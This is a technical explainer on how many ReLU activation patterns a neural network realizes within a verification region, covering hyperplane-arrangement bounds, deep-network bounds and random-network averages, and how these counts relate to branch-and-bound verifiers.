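# How many ReLU activation patterns a verification region contains, and what the number means for branch-and-bound

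## What is an activation pattern, and where does the figure 2^n come from?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a given set. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot rule out a faulty advisory somewhere between the tested points. They proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. The networks are still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of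 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, while the original runs took from seconds to days.

If n neurons can each be on or off, there are 2^n conceivable on/off combinations, and papers on exact verification often give 2^n as the most work an exact answer could require. In many measured cases, actual inputs produce far fewer combinations, mostly where the inputs have few dimensions. The number they produce is also less directly related to the work a verifier does than one might expect.

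### ReLU networks and the verification question

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation, z. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then outputs max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise, and this state is called its phase. Everything else in the network is affine (linear plus a constant), so the phases are the only source of nonlinearity.

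A verification problem consists of such a network, a bounded set of inputs called the verification region, and a property that the output should have throughout that region. The region is usually a box, with an interval for each input. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel, and the property would be that the classifier's label stays the same.

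Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* how to convert a large class of properties to a single form. They append a few layers that compute the property, so that the extended network has a single output that is positive exactly when the property holds. Verifying the property then means checking whether the minimum of that output over the box is positive. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

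### Bounds, and which neurons they leave open

Before any search, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every pre-activation. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the input intervals forward one layer at a time. Take a network small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1, and one hidden layer of three neurons:

- z1 = x1 - 0.5
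- z2 = x1 + 0.5
- z3 = x2

Interval arithmetic puts z1 between -1.5 and 0.5, z2 between -0.5 and 1.5, and z3 between -1 and 1. Each interval contains both negative and positive values.

A neuron is stable if its bounds show that it keeps one phase over the whole region. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats a neuron as always on if its lower bound is above zero, and always off if its upper bound is at or below zero. Any other neuron is unstable. N is the number of hidden neurons, n is the number of unstable ones, and d is the number of inputs. The small network has N = n = 3 and d = 2. An ACAS Xu network has N = 300 and d = 5, but its n changes with the box because a smaller box gives narrower intervals.

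"Unstable" describes a neuron's computed bounds, so an unstable neuron may never actually switch. Suppose the small network had a second-layer neuron with pre-activation max(0, z2) - max(0, z1) + 0.1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two max terms independently, which gives a range from -0.4 to 1.6, so the neuron counts as unstable. But z2 is always exactly z1 + 1, so the first max term is never smaller than the second. The true range is 0.1 to 1.1, and the neuron is always on. A better bounding method would have shown this, lowering n by one and halving 2^n without changing the network.

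### What happens when every phase is fixed

Let Wi and bi hold the weights and biases of hidden layer i, and let Di be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in that layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With the phases known, the first layer outputs D1(W1x + b1), the second outputs D2(W2D1(W1x + b1) + b2), and so on. Every layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the whole network is a single affine function of x.

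Fixing a neuron's phase also imposes a linear inequality on x, because the neuron's pre-activation is affine in x once the phases of the earlier layers are fixed. Minimising the affine output subject to these inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Suppose the small network adds up its three neurons' outputs, with z1 off and z2 and z3 on. The output is then x1 + 0.5 + x2, the permitted inputs have x1 between -0.5 and 0.5 and x2 at least 0, and the minimum is 0, at x1 = -0.5 and x2 = 0.

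With the phases open, the problem needs something extra. The usual device is the big-M encoding, which gives each unstable neuron a binary variable δ and replaces its output a = max(0, z) by four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z - l·(1 - δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces a = 0 and z ≤ 0 (the off phase), and setting δ = 1 forces a = z and z ≥ 0 (the on phase). Stable neurons need no binary variable. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers. The difficulty now comes from those integer variables.

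### Patterns and regions

An activation pattern is an assignment of a phase to every neuron. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use the term for any such assignment, whether or not some input produces it. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use it only for assignments that some input produces. Under the wider usage, a pattern is called realized if at least one input in the verification region produces it, and R is the number of realized patterns.

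The small network has eight patterns, and the box realizes six.

| z1 | z2 | z3 | Inputs that produce the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | x1 > 0.5, x2 > 0 |
| on | on | off | x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0 |
| off | on | on | -0.5 < x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 > 0 |
| off | on | off | -0.5 < x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0 |
| off | off | on | x1 ≤ -0.5, x2 > 0 |
| off | off | off | x1 ≤ -0.5, x2 ≤ 0 |
| on | off | on | none |
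| on | off | off | none |

The two missing patterns would need x1 to be both above 0.5 and at most -0.5, which is impossible. So whenever z1 is on, z2 must be on too, even though each neuron's bounds, taken alone, allow both phases. A phase that follows from phases already fixed is called an implied phase.

The inputs that share one pattern form an activation region. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are convex. As with the linear program above, fixing the phases layer by layer only adds linear inequalities, and a set defined by linear inequalities is convex. In the small network, the regions are six rectangles separated by the lines x1 = 0.5, x1 = -0.5 and x2 = 0. Flat boundaries like these form a hyperplane arrangement, and a classical formula gives the maximum number of cells it can have.

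A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network computes one affine function. The network can compute the same function on two neighbouring activation regions with different patterns, which then belong to the same linear region, although the literature often conflates the two kinds of region. If the small network's output is the sum of its three neurons, each rectangle has its own affine function and there are six linear regions. If z3 instead has an output weight of zero, the boundary at x2 = 0 no longer affects the output, and there are three linear regions but still six activation regions.

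A ReLU network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions (Hanin and Rolnick, Lemma 3). The slope of the output can jump only where some neuron switches, so every boundary between linear regions is also a boundary between activation regions. Removing the other boundaries can merge regions but cannot create new ones. Many activation regions can merge into one linear region when, for instance, a whole layer is off, because the output then no longer depends on the phases of neurons in earlier layers. For typical weights, though, Hanin and Rolnick show that most activation regions compute different functions, so the two counts are usually close.

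Published counts also differ because they use different definitions of "linear region". Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use and proved that the six counts always fall in the same order, with the number of realized patterns the largest. Their example has two inputs and six neurons, so 64 patterns are conceivable, but only seven occur anywhere in the plane. Two of those seven occur only on sets with no area, so counting only full-dimensional regions gives five, and counting linear regions in Hanin and Rolnick's sense gives three. For a verifier that fixes phases, the relevant count is the number of activation patterns, because the verifier treats two patterns as separate cases even when the network computes the same function on both.

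### Branch-and-bound

Checking every pattern would settle any property, but hardly any verifier does this. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines fast bounding with branch-and-bound, which fixes phases one at a time and only where necessary.

The bounding step uses a relaxation, a simpler and looser description of the network that gives guaranteed but inexact bounds on its output. One common relaxation allows each unstable neuron's input z and output a to take any values in the triangle defined by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a no higher than the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the neuron's input interval. For z1 in the small network, that line is 0.25(z1 + 1.5). At z1 = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.375. This slack accumulates across neurons, so the relaxed bound may be too loose to prove a property that holds. Fixing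 a neuron's phase removes that neuron's slack.

The procedure, in the form that Bunel and colleagues give for yes-or-no questions, is short:

1. Use the relaxation to compute a lower bound on the output over the current sub-problem, which at the start is the whole region.
2. If the bound is positive, the property holds there and the sub-problem is closed. If some concrete input gives a negative output, it is a counterexample and the entire search ends.
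3. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and split the sub-problem in two, one part with the neuron on and the other with it off. Return to step 1 for each part.

The branch-and-bound tree records this search. Its root is the original problem, each split adds two nodes below an existing one, and the leaves are the closed sub-problems. Some nodes are infeasible, meaning that no input in the region can produce the combination of phases they fix, such as z1 on and z2 off. A verifier can also recompute the pre-activation bounds after a split, and neurons that were unstable at the root may become stable and need no branching.

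How much a split helps depends on the bounding method. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that basic bound propagation handles each neuron independently and cannot apply the new inequality (z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0) to the rest of the network, so a split may not tighten the bounds directly. β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, includes the inequality through extra multipliers that it optimises along with the bounds.

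Verifiers can also split the input box into smaller boxes instead of fixing phases. Bunel and colleagues found this highly effective for small problems with few inputs but often inadequate for large networks. Every smaller box contains inputs, so this method never creates an infeasible node, and the amount of computation it needs is not directly related to 2^n.

### Where 2^n enters

Each unstable neuron contributes one binary choice, represented by one δ in the big-M encoding or one possible split in the tree. So n unstable neurons have 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^n full assignments. A search that never closed a sub-problem early and never found an implied phase would build a tree with 2^n leaves and 2^n - 1 splits. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) train a program to choose splits, penalising each choice by the number of splits made below it divided by the number that a full tree would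 have needed.

Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a solver which treats each of n ReLUs as an either-or choice "ends up splitting the problem into 2^n sub-problems" in the worst case. They reported that they and others had seen this behaviour in practice, and that the naive method therefore works only for very small networks. Their n counts every ReLU in the network, so for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300, the figure is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

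More recent papers count only the unstable neurons. In an appendix on complexity, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) considers U unstable neurons whose activation function has at most K linear pieces, and states that "the number of global activation patterns is bounded by K^U". It concludes that the number of sub-problems for any exact verifier that distinguishes the pieces grows, in the worst case, at least as fast as K^U. A ReLU has two pieces, which gives "the familiar exponential scaling Ω(2^U)". The paper adds that each unstable neuron stabilised by better bounds halves the worst-case number of sub-problems.

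That passage makes two claims, and the first does not imply the second. The first, that there are at most 2^U patterns, is certain, because each of the U unstable neurons has two possible phases. The second, that a verifier must handle at least 2^U sub-problems, is a claim about the worst case. It requires a network, a region and a property for which that many patterns occur and the relaxation resolves almost no sub-problems until every phase is fixed. Some regions do contain every pattern. For example, if n neurons each read a different input, with z equal to that input, a box around zero contains all 2^n patterns. In the small network, the box contains only six patterns, but the formula gives eight. The formula depends only on the number of unstable neurons, so it gives the same value whether or not all the patterns occur.

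*E-Globe* (2026) treats verification as a search over binary vectors with one entry per ReLU. Each vector corresponds to the polyhedron of inputs on which the network's ReLUs have exactly those phases. With n ReLUs there are 2^n vectors, but some of their polyhedra may be empty.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One VNN-COMP benchmark illustrates this by turning random logic formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer, so that a verifier's answer for each network also decides whether its formula has a solution. The NP-completeness result is about the whole family of possible networks, so it doesn't determine how many activation patterns a particular trained network has in a particular box.

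The split counts from 2017 are already far below the worst case. For one of the ACAS Xu properties, Katz and colleagues needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. The number of splits does not measure R either. They report that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often fixed all the others. A sub-problem can also close while it still contains many realized patterns.

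## How many patterns can a network realize at most in a given region?

In the small network of the previous section, three lines divide a square and two of the eight patterns never occur. A given number of lines can divide a plane into only a limited number of regions, and a similar limit holds in higher dimensions. For a network with one hidden layer, this limit gives the exact maximum number of patterns, which is far below 2^n when there are few inputs. For deeper networks, only upper and lower bounds are known in general, and both can be very large even with a few inputs.

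### One hidden layer

Each first-layer neuron switches between active and inactive at a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. A pattern specifies one side of every hyperplane, so counting the patterns that occur means counting the cells of the hyperplane arrangement.

Two crossing lines cut the plane into four cells. A third line that crosses both, away from the point where they meet, passes through three of the four cells and splits each in two, which makes seven. It does not pass through the fourth cell, so one of the eight patterns is always missing. In the small network, two of the three lines are parallel, so there are only six cells.

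Stanley (2006), in *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, proves the general rule behind this. When a new hyperplane H joins an arrangement, it splits exactly those cells that it passes through. The older hyperplanes cut H itself into pieces, and each piece lies inside one of the cells that H splits. So the number of new cells equals the number of pieces of H, and counting those is the same problem with one dimension fewer. Let A(n, d) be the largest number of cells that n hyperplanes can create in d dimensions. Then

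A(n, d) = A(n - 1, d) + A(n - 1, d - 1), with A(0, d) = A(n, 0) = 1.

The solution is

A(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. It satisfies the recursion because C(n - 1, i) + C(n - 1, i - 1) = C(n, i). In the plane the three terms have a direct meaning: one cell to begin with, one more for each line, and one more for each crossing.

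An arrangement reaches this maximum when it is in general position. In the plane, this means no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Hyperplanes with randomly chosen weights and biases are almost always in general position.

| Hyperplanes | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
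| 6 | 7 | 22 | 42 | 64 |

Inputs that lie exactly on a boundary do not raise the maximum, although they can produce patterns that occur nowhere else. Suppose we pick one input for each realized pattern and lower every bias by a tiny amount. Neurons that were on at those inputs stay on, and neurons that were at exactly zero drop below it. Each pattern then has its own full-dimensional cell, so the formula covers it.

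For 125 neurons and two inputs, the formula gives 1 + 125 + 7,750 = 7,876 patterns, while 2^125 is about 4 × 10^37. For 300 neurons and five inputs, it gives 19,918,128,986 patterns, or about 2.0 × 10^10, while 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. The last term of the formula, C(300, 5), accounts for almost all of the 19,918,128,986 patterns.

When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to n^d/d!, as Hanin and Rolnick note, so it grows like a power of n. With five inputs, doubling the number of neurons from 300 to 600 multiplies the maximum by about 32, while it squares 2^n. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, suggest comparing networks by the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is the number of neurons that would give the same total if each could switch independently. On that scale, one layer of 300 neurons with five inputs is equivalent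 to at most about 34 independent neurons.

For a fixed number of neurons n, the formula rules out fewer patterns as the number of inputs d grows. If n is at most d, it rules out none, because the sum includes every C(n, i) from i = 0 to i = n, and these add up to 2^n by the binomial theorem. At n = 2d + 1, the formula still allows half of all patterns, because the sum covers exactly half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, so for a layer of 1,569 neurons that takes the image as input, the formula rules out only half of the patterns.

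### Two extreme cases

The earlier example, in which each neuron has its own input, is one extreme. If neuron i computes ReLU(xi) on the box [-1, 1]^d, we can produce any pattern by setting each xi to 0.5 or -0.5, so the network realizes all 2^d patterns in the box.

If n neurons have the same weight vector but different biases, their boundaries are parallel. As an input moves across these boundaries, the neurons turn on one at a time in a fixed order, so the only possible patterns are "none on", "the first on", "the first two on" and so forth. This gives n + 1 patterns, however many inputs the network has.

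These cases differ in the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the weight vectors span. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) proves that this rank can replace d in the formula. The rank is 1 for the parallel neurons, which gives A(n, 1) = n + 1, and d, the highest possible, for the neurons that read separate inputs.

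Many arrangements fall in between. Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, use a standard formula for hyperplanes that come in m parallel families of at most k each. It is the same sum up to d, with C(m, i)·k^i in place of C(n, i). Two vertical and two horizontal lines give 1 + 2·2 + 1·4 = 9 cells, while four lines in general position give 11. (Su and Liu need the formula for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have learned functions on their connections. Several switching points on one connection produce parallel cuts.)

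So even for one hidden layer, n and d set only an upper bound on R. Within that bound, a network's R depends on the directions and positions of its boundaries.

### Why depth can exceed the one-layer count

A second-layer neuron takes the outputs of the first layer as input. Inside one first-layer cell those outputs are affine in x, so the neuron's boundary is flat there. In the neighbouring cell a different set of first-layer neurons is on, which changes the affine function, so the boundary continues at another angle or stops. Hanin and Rolnick call the result a bent hyperplane.

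One neuron's boundary can even consist of separate pieces. Serra and colleagues give an example with a single input x. The first layer has two neurons, with outputs max(0, x) and max(0, 1 - x). A third neuron, in the second layer, takes four times the first output plus twice the second, minus 3. Its pre-activation is -2x - 1 for x below 0, 2x - 1 between 0 and 1, and 4x - 3 above 1. The third neuron is therefore on below -0.5, off from -0.5 to 0.5, and on again above 0.5. Together, the three neurons have four switching points (-0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) and realize five patterns, whereas three neurons in one layer have at most three switching points and four patterns.

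Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, turned this effect into a systematic construction, which they describe as folding. Start with one input x and p neurons:

h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, 2(x - 1)), h3 = max(0, 2(x - 2)), …, hp = max(0, 2(x - (p - 1))).

The alternating sum of their outputs, h1 - h2 + h3 - …, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, because only h1 is active there. At x = 1 the second neuron activates and contributes a slope of -2, so the sum falls back to 0 at x = 2, where the third neuron makes it rise again. The sum therefore zigzags between 0 and 1, and each of the p unit intervals covers that whole range once, like a strip of paper folded onto a single segment. Computing the sum needs no extra neurons, because the next layer can absorb the signs into its weights.

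A later neuron that switches when the folded value passes 0.3 switches at x = 0.3, 1.7, 2.3, 3.7 and so on, once per fold. If the next layer folds the interval again, the number of switching points multiplies. With d inputs, the construction divides each layer's neurons into d groups, and each group folds one input.

In an example with two inputs and two layers of four neurons, the first layer uses two neurons per input to fold the four unit squares of [0, 2] × [0, 2] onto one. The second layer draws four lines in general position across that square, with all six crossings inside it, and so divides it into 11 cells. Unfolding gives 4 × 11 = 44 cells in the input space. Each has its own activation pattern, because the first-layer phases differ between the four unit squares. Eight neurons in a single layer could produce at most A(8, 2) = 37 patterns.

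In general, for L layers of widths w1, …, wL, each at least d, some choice of weights yields at least

(⌊w1/d⌋ · … · ⌊w(L-1)/d⌋)^d · A(wL, d)

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Serra and colleagues improve this by replacing each ⌊w/d⌋ with ⌊w/d⌋ + 1, provided that every layer has at least 3d neurons.

For a network with one input and at least three neurons in every layer, the maximum is exactly (w1 + 1)(w2 + 1)…(wL + 1), where wi is the number of neurons in layer i. A small input dimension therefore keeps the maximum low only if the network is also shallow. Twelve neurons can realize at most 13 patterns in one layer, but up to 125 in three layers of four. With 300 neurons in 100 layers of three, the maximum is 4^100 = 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60.

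Montúfar and colleagues point out that every linear region of these networks has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights preserves all the regions. Networks with such high counts therefore have positive probability under any reasonable random choice of weights, though the probability may be tiny. The average count that Hanin and Rolnick prove for random networks is far lower.

### Upper bounds for deep networks

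The simplest upper bound is the 2^N of the previous section. Montúfar tightened it in 2017 by applying the arrangement formula one layer at a time. Inside a single cell of the earlier layers, layer l contributes wl flat boundaries, which cut that cell into at most A(wl, d) pieces. Multiplying over the layers gives

A(w1, d1) · A(w2, d2) · … · A(wL, dL),

where dl is the smallest of d and the widths of all layers before l. The dl account for narrow layers. If some layer has only k neurons, everything after it depends on the input through k numbers, so later boundaries have at most k independent directions inside any cell. In the extreme case of a first layer with one neuron, all later boundaries are parallel to each other in the input space, as Serra and colleagues observe.

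Serra and colleagues noticed that the bottleneck is tighter than the width suggests, because a neuron that is off outputs zero and passes nothing on. In a cell where only k neurons of a layer are on, the later layers see at most k independent directions, however wide that layer is. Once lost, a dimension cannot come back in a later layer. Their bound is the sum of the products

C(w1, j1) · C(w2, j2) · … · C(wL, jL)

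over all whole numbers j1, …, jL in which each jl lies between 0 and the smallest of d, wl and the differences w1 - j1, …, w(l-1) - j(l-1). Here jl stands for the number of neurons that are off in layer l, so the differences are the numbers still on. The bound cannot know how many neurons are on in each cell of a particular network, so it assumes the combination that leaves the most on.

A network with two inputs, two neurons in the first layer and six in the second shows the difference. The first layer makes at most four cells. Montúfar's formula counts A(6, 2) = 22 pieces in each cell, the most that the six second-layer boundaries can make, for a total of 88. But only one of the four cells has both first-layer neurons on. Two cells have a single neuron on, so the six boundaries are parallel there and cut each cell into at most seven pieces. In the last cell both neurons are off, so the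 second layer receives constant zeros and the cell stays in one piece. The total is at most 22 + 7 + 7 + 1 = 37.

The following table compares ways to arrange eight neurons over two inputs. The last column is the number of linear regions that the original folding construction guarantees for suitable weights.

| Layer widths | 2^N | Montúfar (2017) | Serra and colleagues | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
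| 8 | 256 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 2, 6 | 256 | 88 | 37 | 22 |
| 4, 4 | 256 | 121 | 121 | 44 |
| 6, 2 | 256 | 88 | 88 | 36 |

Moving the narrow layer from the back to the front lowers the bound of Serra and colleagues from 88 to 37 but leaves Montúfar's at 88. The two bounds agree whenever every layer except the last has at least 2d neurons, because enough neurons are then always active to carry all d dimensions. Hinz and van de Geer (2018) generalized this method into a framework that tracks, layer by layer, how many regions have an image of each dimension.

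For networks of realistic size with few inputs, the upper bounds are very large. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers of 50. Both bounds then equal A(50, 5)^6, or about 1.8 × 10^38. The improved folding construction shows that some network of this shape has at least 2.6 × 10^32 linear regions. On the logarithmic scale, the maximum corresponds to between 108 and 127 freely switching neurons, compared with 34 for the same 300 neurons in one layer. The often-quoted 2.0 × 10^10, which is the one-layer maximum, is therefore not an upper bound for an ACAS Xu network, and any claim that such a network has few patterns must rest on its actual weights. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) list the same bounds for a restricted input domain and add that trained networks typically do not reach them, citing counts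 by Serra and colleagues among others.

With many inputs, the comparison between deep and shallow networks reverses. If d is at least N, a single layer can realize all 2^N patterns. A network with two or more layers, each reading only the one before, cannot, because the later layers receive a constant input whenever every first-layer neuron is off. With eight or more inputs, one layer of eight neurons reaches 256 patterns, while the bound of Serra and colleagues limits two layers of four to 163. They prove that, for layers of equal width, the ratio of the deep maximum to the shallow one tends to zero as layers are added and d keeps pace with N. The deep maximum can still grow exponentially with N, so the falling ratio is of little help to a verifier.

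### What a small box changes

The maximum number of patterns over all possible weights is the same for a tiny box as for the whole input space. For any network, some box is large enough to contain one input for each pattern the network realizes. Rescaling the first-layer weights and shifting the first-layer biases maps any smaller box onto this one, so the modified network realizes just as many patterns in the smaller box. A small verification region reduces the number of patterns only because the weights are fixed before the region is chosen.

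For a fixed network, shrinking the box leaves some boundaries outside it. With one hidden layer and two inputs, if no three lines meet at one point, the number of cells in the box is one, plus the number of lines that cross the box, plus the number of crossings inside it. The small network has three lines and two crossings in its box, which gives six cells. Once a box around a point is small enough, only the boundaries through that point remain in it. If the first-layer hyperplanes are in general position, at most d of them meet at any point, so such a box contains at most 2^d first-layer patterns.

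Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound the number of linear regions in a ball of radius r around a given input. They evaluate every pre-activation at the centre and then bound how far it can move within the ball. A first-layer neuron's pre-activation can move by at most r times the length of its weight vector. Suppose the weights are (3, 4), with length 5, and the pre-activation at the centre is 1. With r = 0.1, the pre-activation can move by at most 0.5, so the neuron cannot switch. With r = 0.4, it can move by up to 2, so the neuron might switch.

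For later layers, if incoming neurons are affine in the input throughout the ball, the method merges their weights before measuring the length, so opposing effects cancel. For the remaining incoming neurons, it adds up the largest possible movements. If C neurons in the whole network might switch, the ball meets at most 2^C linear regions. When C is zero, the bound is exact because the network is a single affine function on the ball.

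C is the previous section's n, computed with one particular bounding method, so 2^C is the same bound as 2^n. It improves on 2^N only by discarding neurons that cannot switch, and it ignores how the remaining neurons' boundaries intersect. For one hidden layer with two inputs and C = 125, it allows 4 × 10^37 regions, while the arrangement formula allows 7,876.

The arrangement bounds can count only the unstable neurons of each layer as cuts, because a stable neuron has no boundary inside the region. Stable neurons that are on still affect the dimension, because they pass information to the next layer. Serra and Ramalingam refine the bound for a bounded input domain in this way, and also account for how the phases of one layer restrict those of the next. For instance, a neuron with a bias of zero or less can be on only if at least one neuron that feeds it through a positive weight is on. In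 cells where all of those input neurons are off, it is stable and adds no cut.

How far the geometric bound falls below 2^n depends on how many unstable neurons share a layer. Suppose a small box leaves ten unstable neurons in each of the six layers of an ACAS Xu network, so that n = 60. Montúfar's formula with ten cuts per layer gives A(10, 5)^6 = 638^6, or about 6.7 × 10^16, which is only 17 times smaller than 2^60, or about 1.2 × 10^18. With five unstable neurons per layer, the formula gives 32^6 = 2^30, which is exactly 2^n. In general, counting cuts layer by layer rules out no patterns when no layer has more than d unstable neurons and no narrow layer has reduced the dimension.

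## How many patterns does a random or trained network realize on average?

The folding networks of the previous section realize very many patterns because each layer's output zigzags across exactly the range in which the next layer's neurons switch. Random weights rarely produce this alignment, and training does not seem to produce it either. Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound on the average number of activation regions in a random network. The bound depends on the numbers of neurons and inputs, but not directly on the number of layers. They also counted regions in small networks during training, and the counts stayed close to their values at initialization.

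### The bound for random weights

Take a network with random weights and biases, and a fixed cube of inputs with side length δ. If δ is large enough, the expected number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(T·N)^d / d! when N ≥ d, and 2^N when N ≤ d.

Here T is a constant that depends on the distribution of the weights and biases. The second case applies to an image network with fewer neurons than pixels, and it is no better than counting every conceivable pattern.

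The weights must have a joint probability density, which rules out exact coincidences among them. So must the biases, even once all the weights are known. The network also may not reuse a weight in several places, as convolutional networks do, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result to hold for those. Two further conditions determine T:

- The gradient of a pre-activation z is the vector of its slopes in each input direction. For every neuron, every input x and every power m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^m must be at most C_grad^m.
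- For any k neurons, the probability density of their biases, given all the other weights and biases, must never exceed C_bias^k.

The first condition limits how quickly a pre-activation changes as the input moves. The second prevents the biases from clustering in a narrow range. In a new network with independent biases, C_bias is the peak of the bias density. He initialization, the usual choice for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs. C_grad then has an upper bound that depends only on the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. For six layers of 50 neurons, that sum is 0.12. Earlier work found that signals in a new network become numerically unstable unless the sum is small, so a network stable enough to train will usually start with a moderate C_grad.

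T is a rate per unit of length. In a cube of side δ, the bound on the number of regions is (TδN)^d / d!, where Tδ is roughly how often one neuron switches along an edge of the cube. The theorem does not give a value for T, and the last steps of the proof enlarge it by a factor of 16. With five inputs, that factor alone multiplies the bound by 16^5, or about a million. The theorem is therefore much more useful for growth rates than for estimating the count in a particular network. For fixed constants, the bound grows with N as fast as the one-layer maximum does, regardless of the number of layers.

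### Why a neuron rarely switches many times

With a single input, activation regions are intervals, and the argument is short:

1. As the input moves from a to b, a new region can begin only where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. The number of regions is at most one plus the total number of crossings.
2. Write a neuron's pre-activation as s(x) + β, where s is the weighted sum of its inputs and β is the bias. A crossing is a point where the graph of s meets the horizontal line at height -β.
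3. Integrating the number of meeting points over all possible heights gives the total distance that s travels up and down, which is the integral of |s'(x)| from a to b.
4. The density of β is at most C_bias and the average of |s'(x)| is at most C_grad, so the neuron has at most C_bias · C_grad · (b - a) crossings on average.

For N neurons, the expected number of regions is therefore at most 1 + N · C_bias · C_grad · (b - a). The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents a simplified version of the theorem in which only the biases are random.

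In the folding construction, s crosses the range between 0 and 1 p times, so a neuron whose switching height lies in that range switches p times. But if we draw the neuron's bias uniformly between -10 and 10, its switching height falls between 0 and 1 with probability 1/20, so it switches p/20 times on average. For the neuron to switch p times at almost any bias, s would have to cross the whole interval from -10 to 10 p times, with slopes 20 times as steep. Many crossings therefore require either large slopes or a close match between slopes and biases. Hanin and Rolnick consider both unlikely at a proper initialization and hard to learn by gradient descent.

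In *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) later found the average itself for networks with one input. They proved that, under He initialization with random nonzero biases, the expected number of points where the output changes slope, divided by N, tends to 1 as all the layers become wide. Each first-layer neuron switches exactly once. A neuron in a deeper layer may switch several times or never, but it also switches once on average over the whole input line.

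Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, start from networks of finite width and obtain the location of the switches as well. Under He initialization with bias variance σ², a neuron in layer ℓ of a wide network switches near input t at an average rate of

√(2ℓ)·σ / (π(2t² + ℓσ²))

per unit of length. This adds up to 1 over the whole line for every ℓ, but at t = 0 the rate is proportional to 1/√ℓ. Near the origin, a fourth-layer neuron switches half as often as a first-layer neuron, and far from the origin it switches more often. So depth can affect the count in a bounded region even when it leaves the total unchanged. The general version of the formula is accurate at moderate widths. With all variance parameters set to 1 and two layers of 64 neurons, it predicts 54.33 linear pieces between -1 and 1, and simulated networks had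 53.92 on average.

### From one input to d inputs

The same argument gives on the order of N regions per unit of length along any straight line through a d-dimensional input space. This suggests at most on the order of N^d regions per unit of volume.

The proof of that result counts corners. An activation region, cut off at the faces of the cube, is a bounded convex shape, so it has at least one corner. A corner in the interior of the cube is a point where the boundaries of d neurons meet. There are C(N, d) ways to choose the d neurons, and the expected number of such points per unit of volume is at most T^d · C(N, d). At most 2^d regions touch each point, because only those d neurons can change phase nearby. When N is much larger than d, C(N, d) is close to N^d/d!, which gives the formula.

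Corners can also lie on the cube's faces and edges, where fewer boundaries need to meet. Including these, the expected number of regions is at most

2^d · [C(d, 0)·C(N, 0) + C(d, 1)·C(N, 1)·(Tδ) + … + C(d, d)·C(N, d)·(Tδ)^d],

where T does not yet include the factor of 16. To simplify this sum, the proof assumes that δ is greater than 1/T, so that (Tδ)^d is the largest of the powers. Some such condition is unavoidable: even the tiniest cube meets at least one region, so the number of regions per unit of volume grows without limit as the cube shrinks. Many verification regions are small, and for them the longer sum is the more informative bound. If Tδ is well below 1/(dN), the first term dominates, and adding neurons hardly changes the bound.

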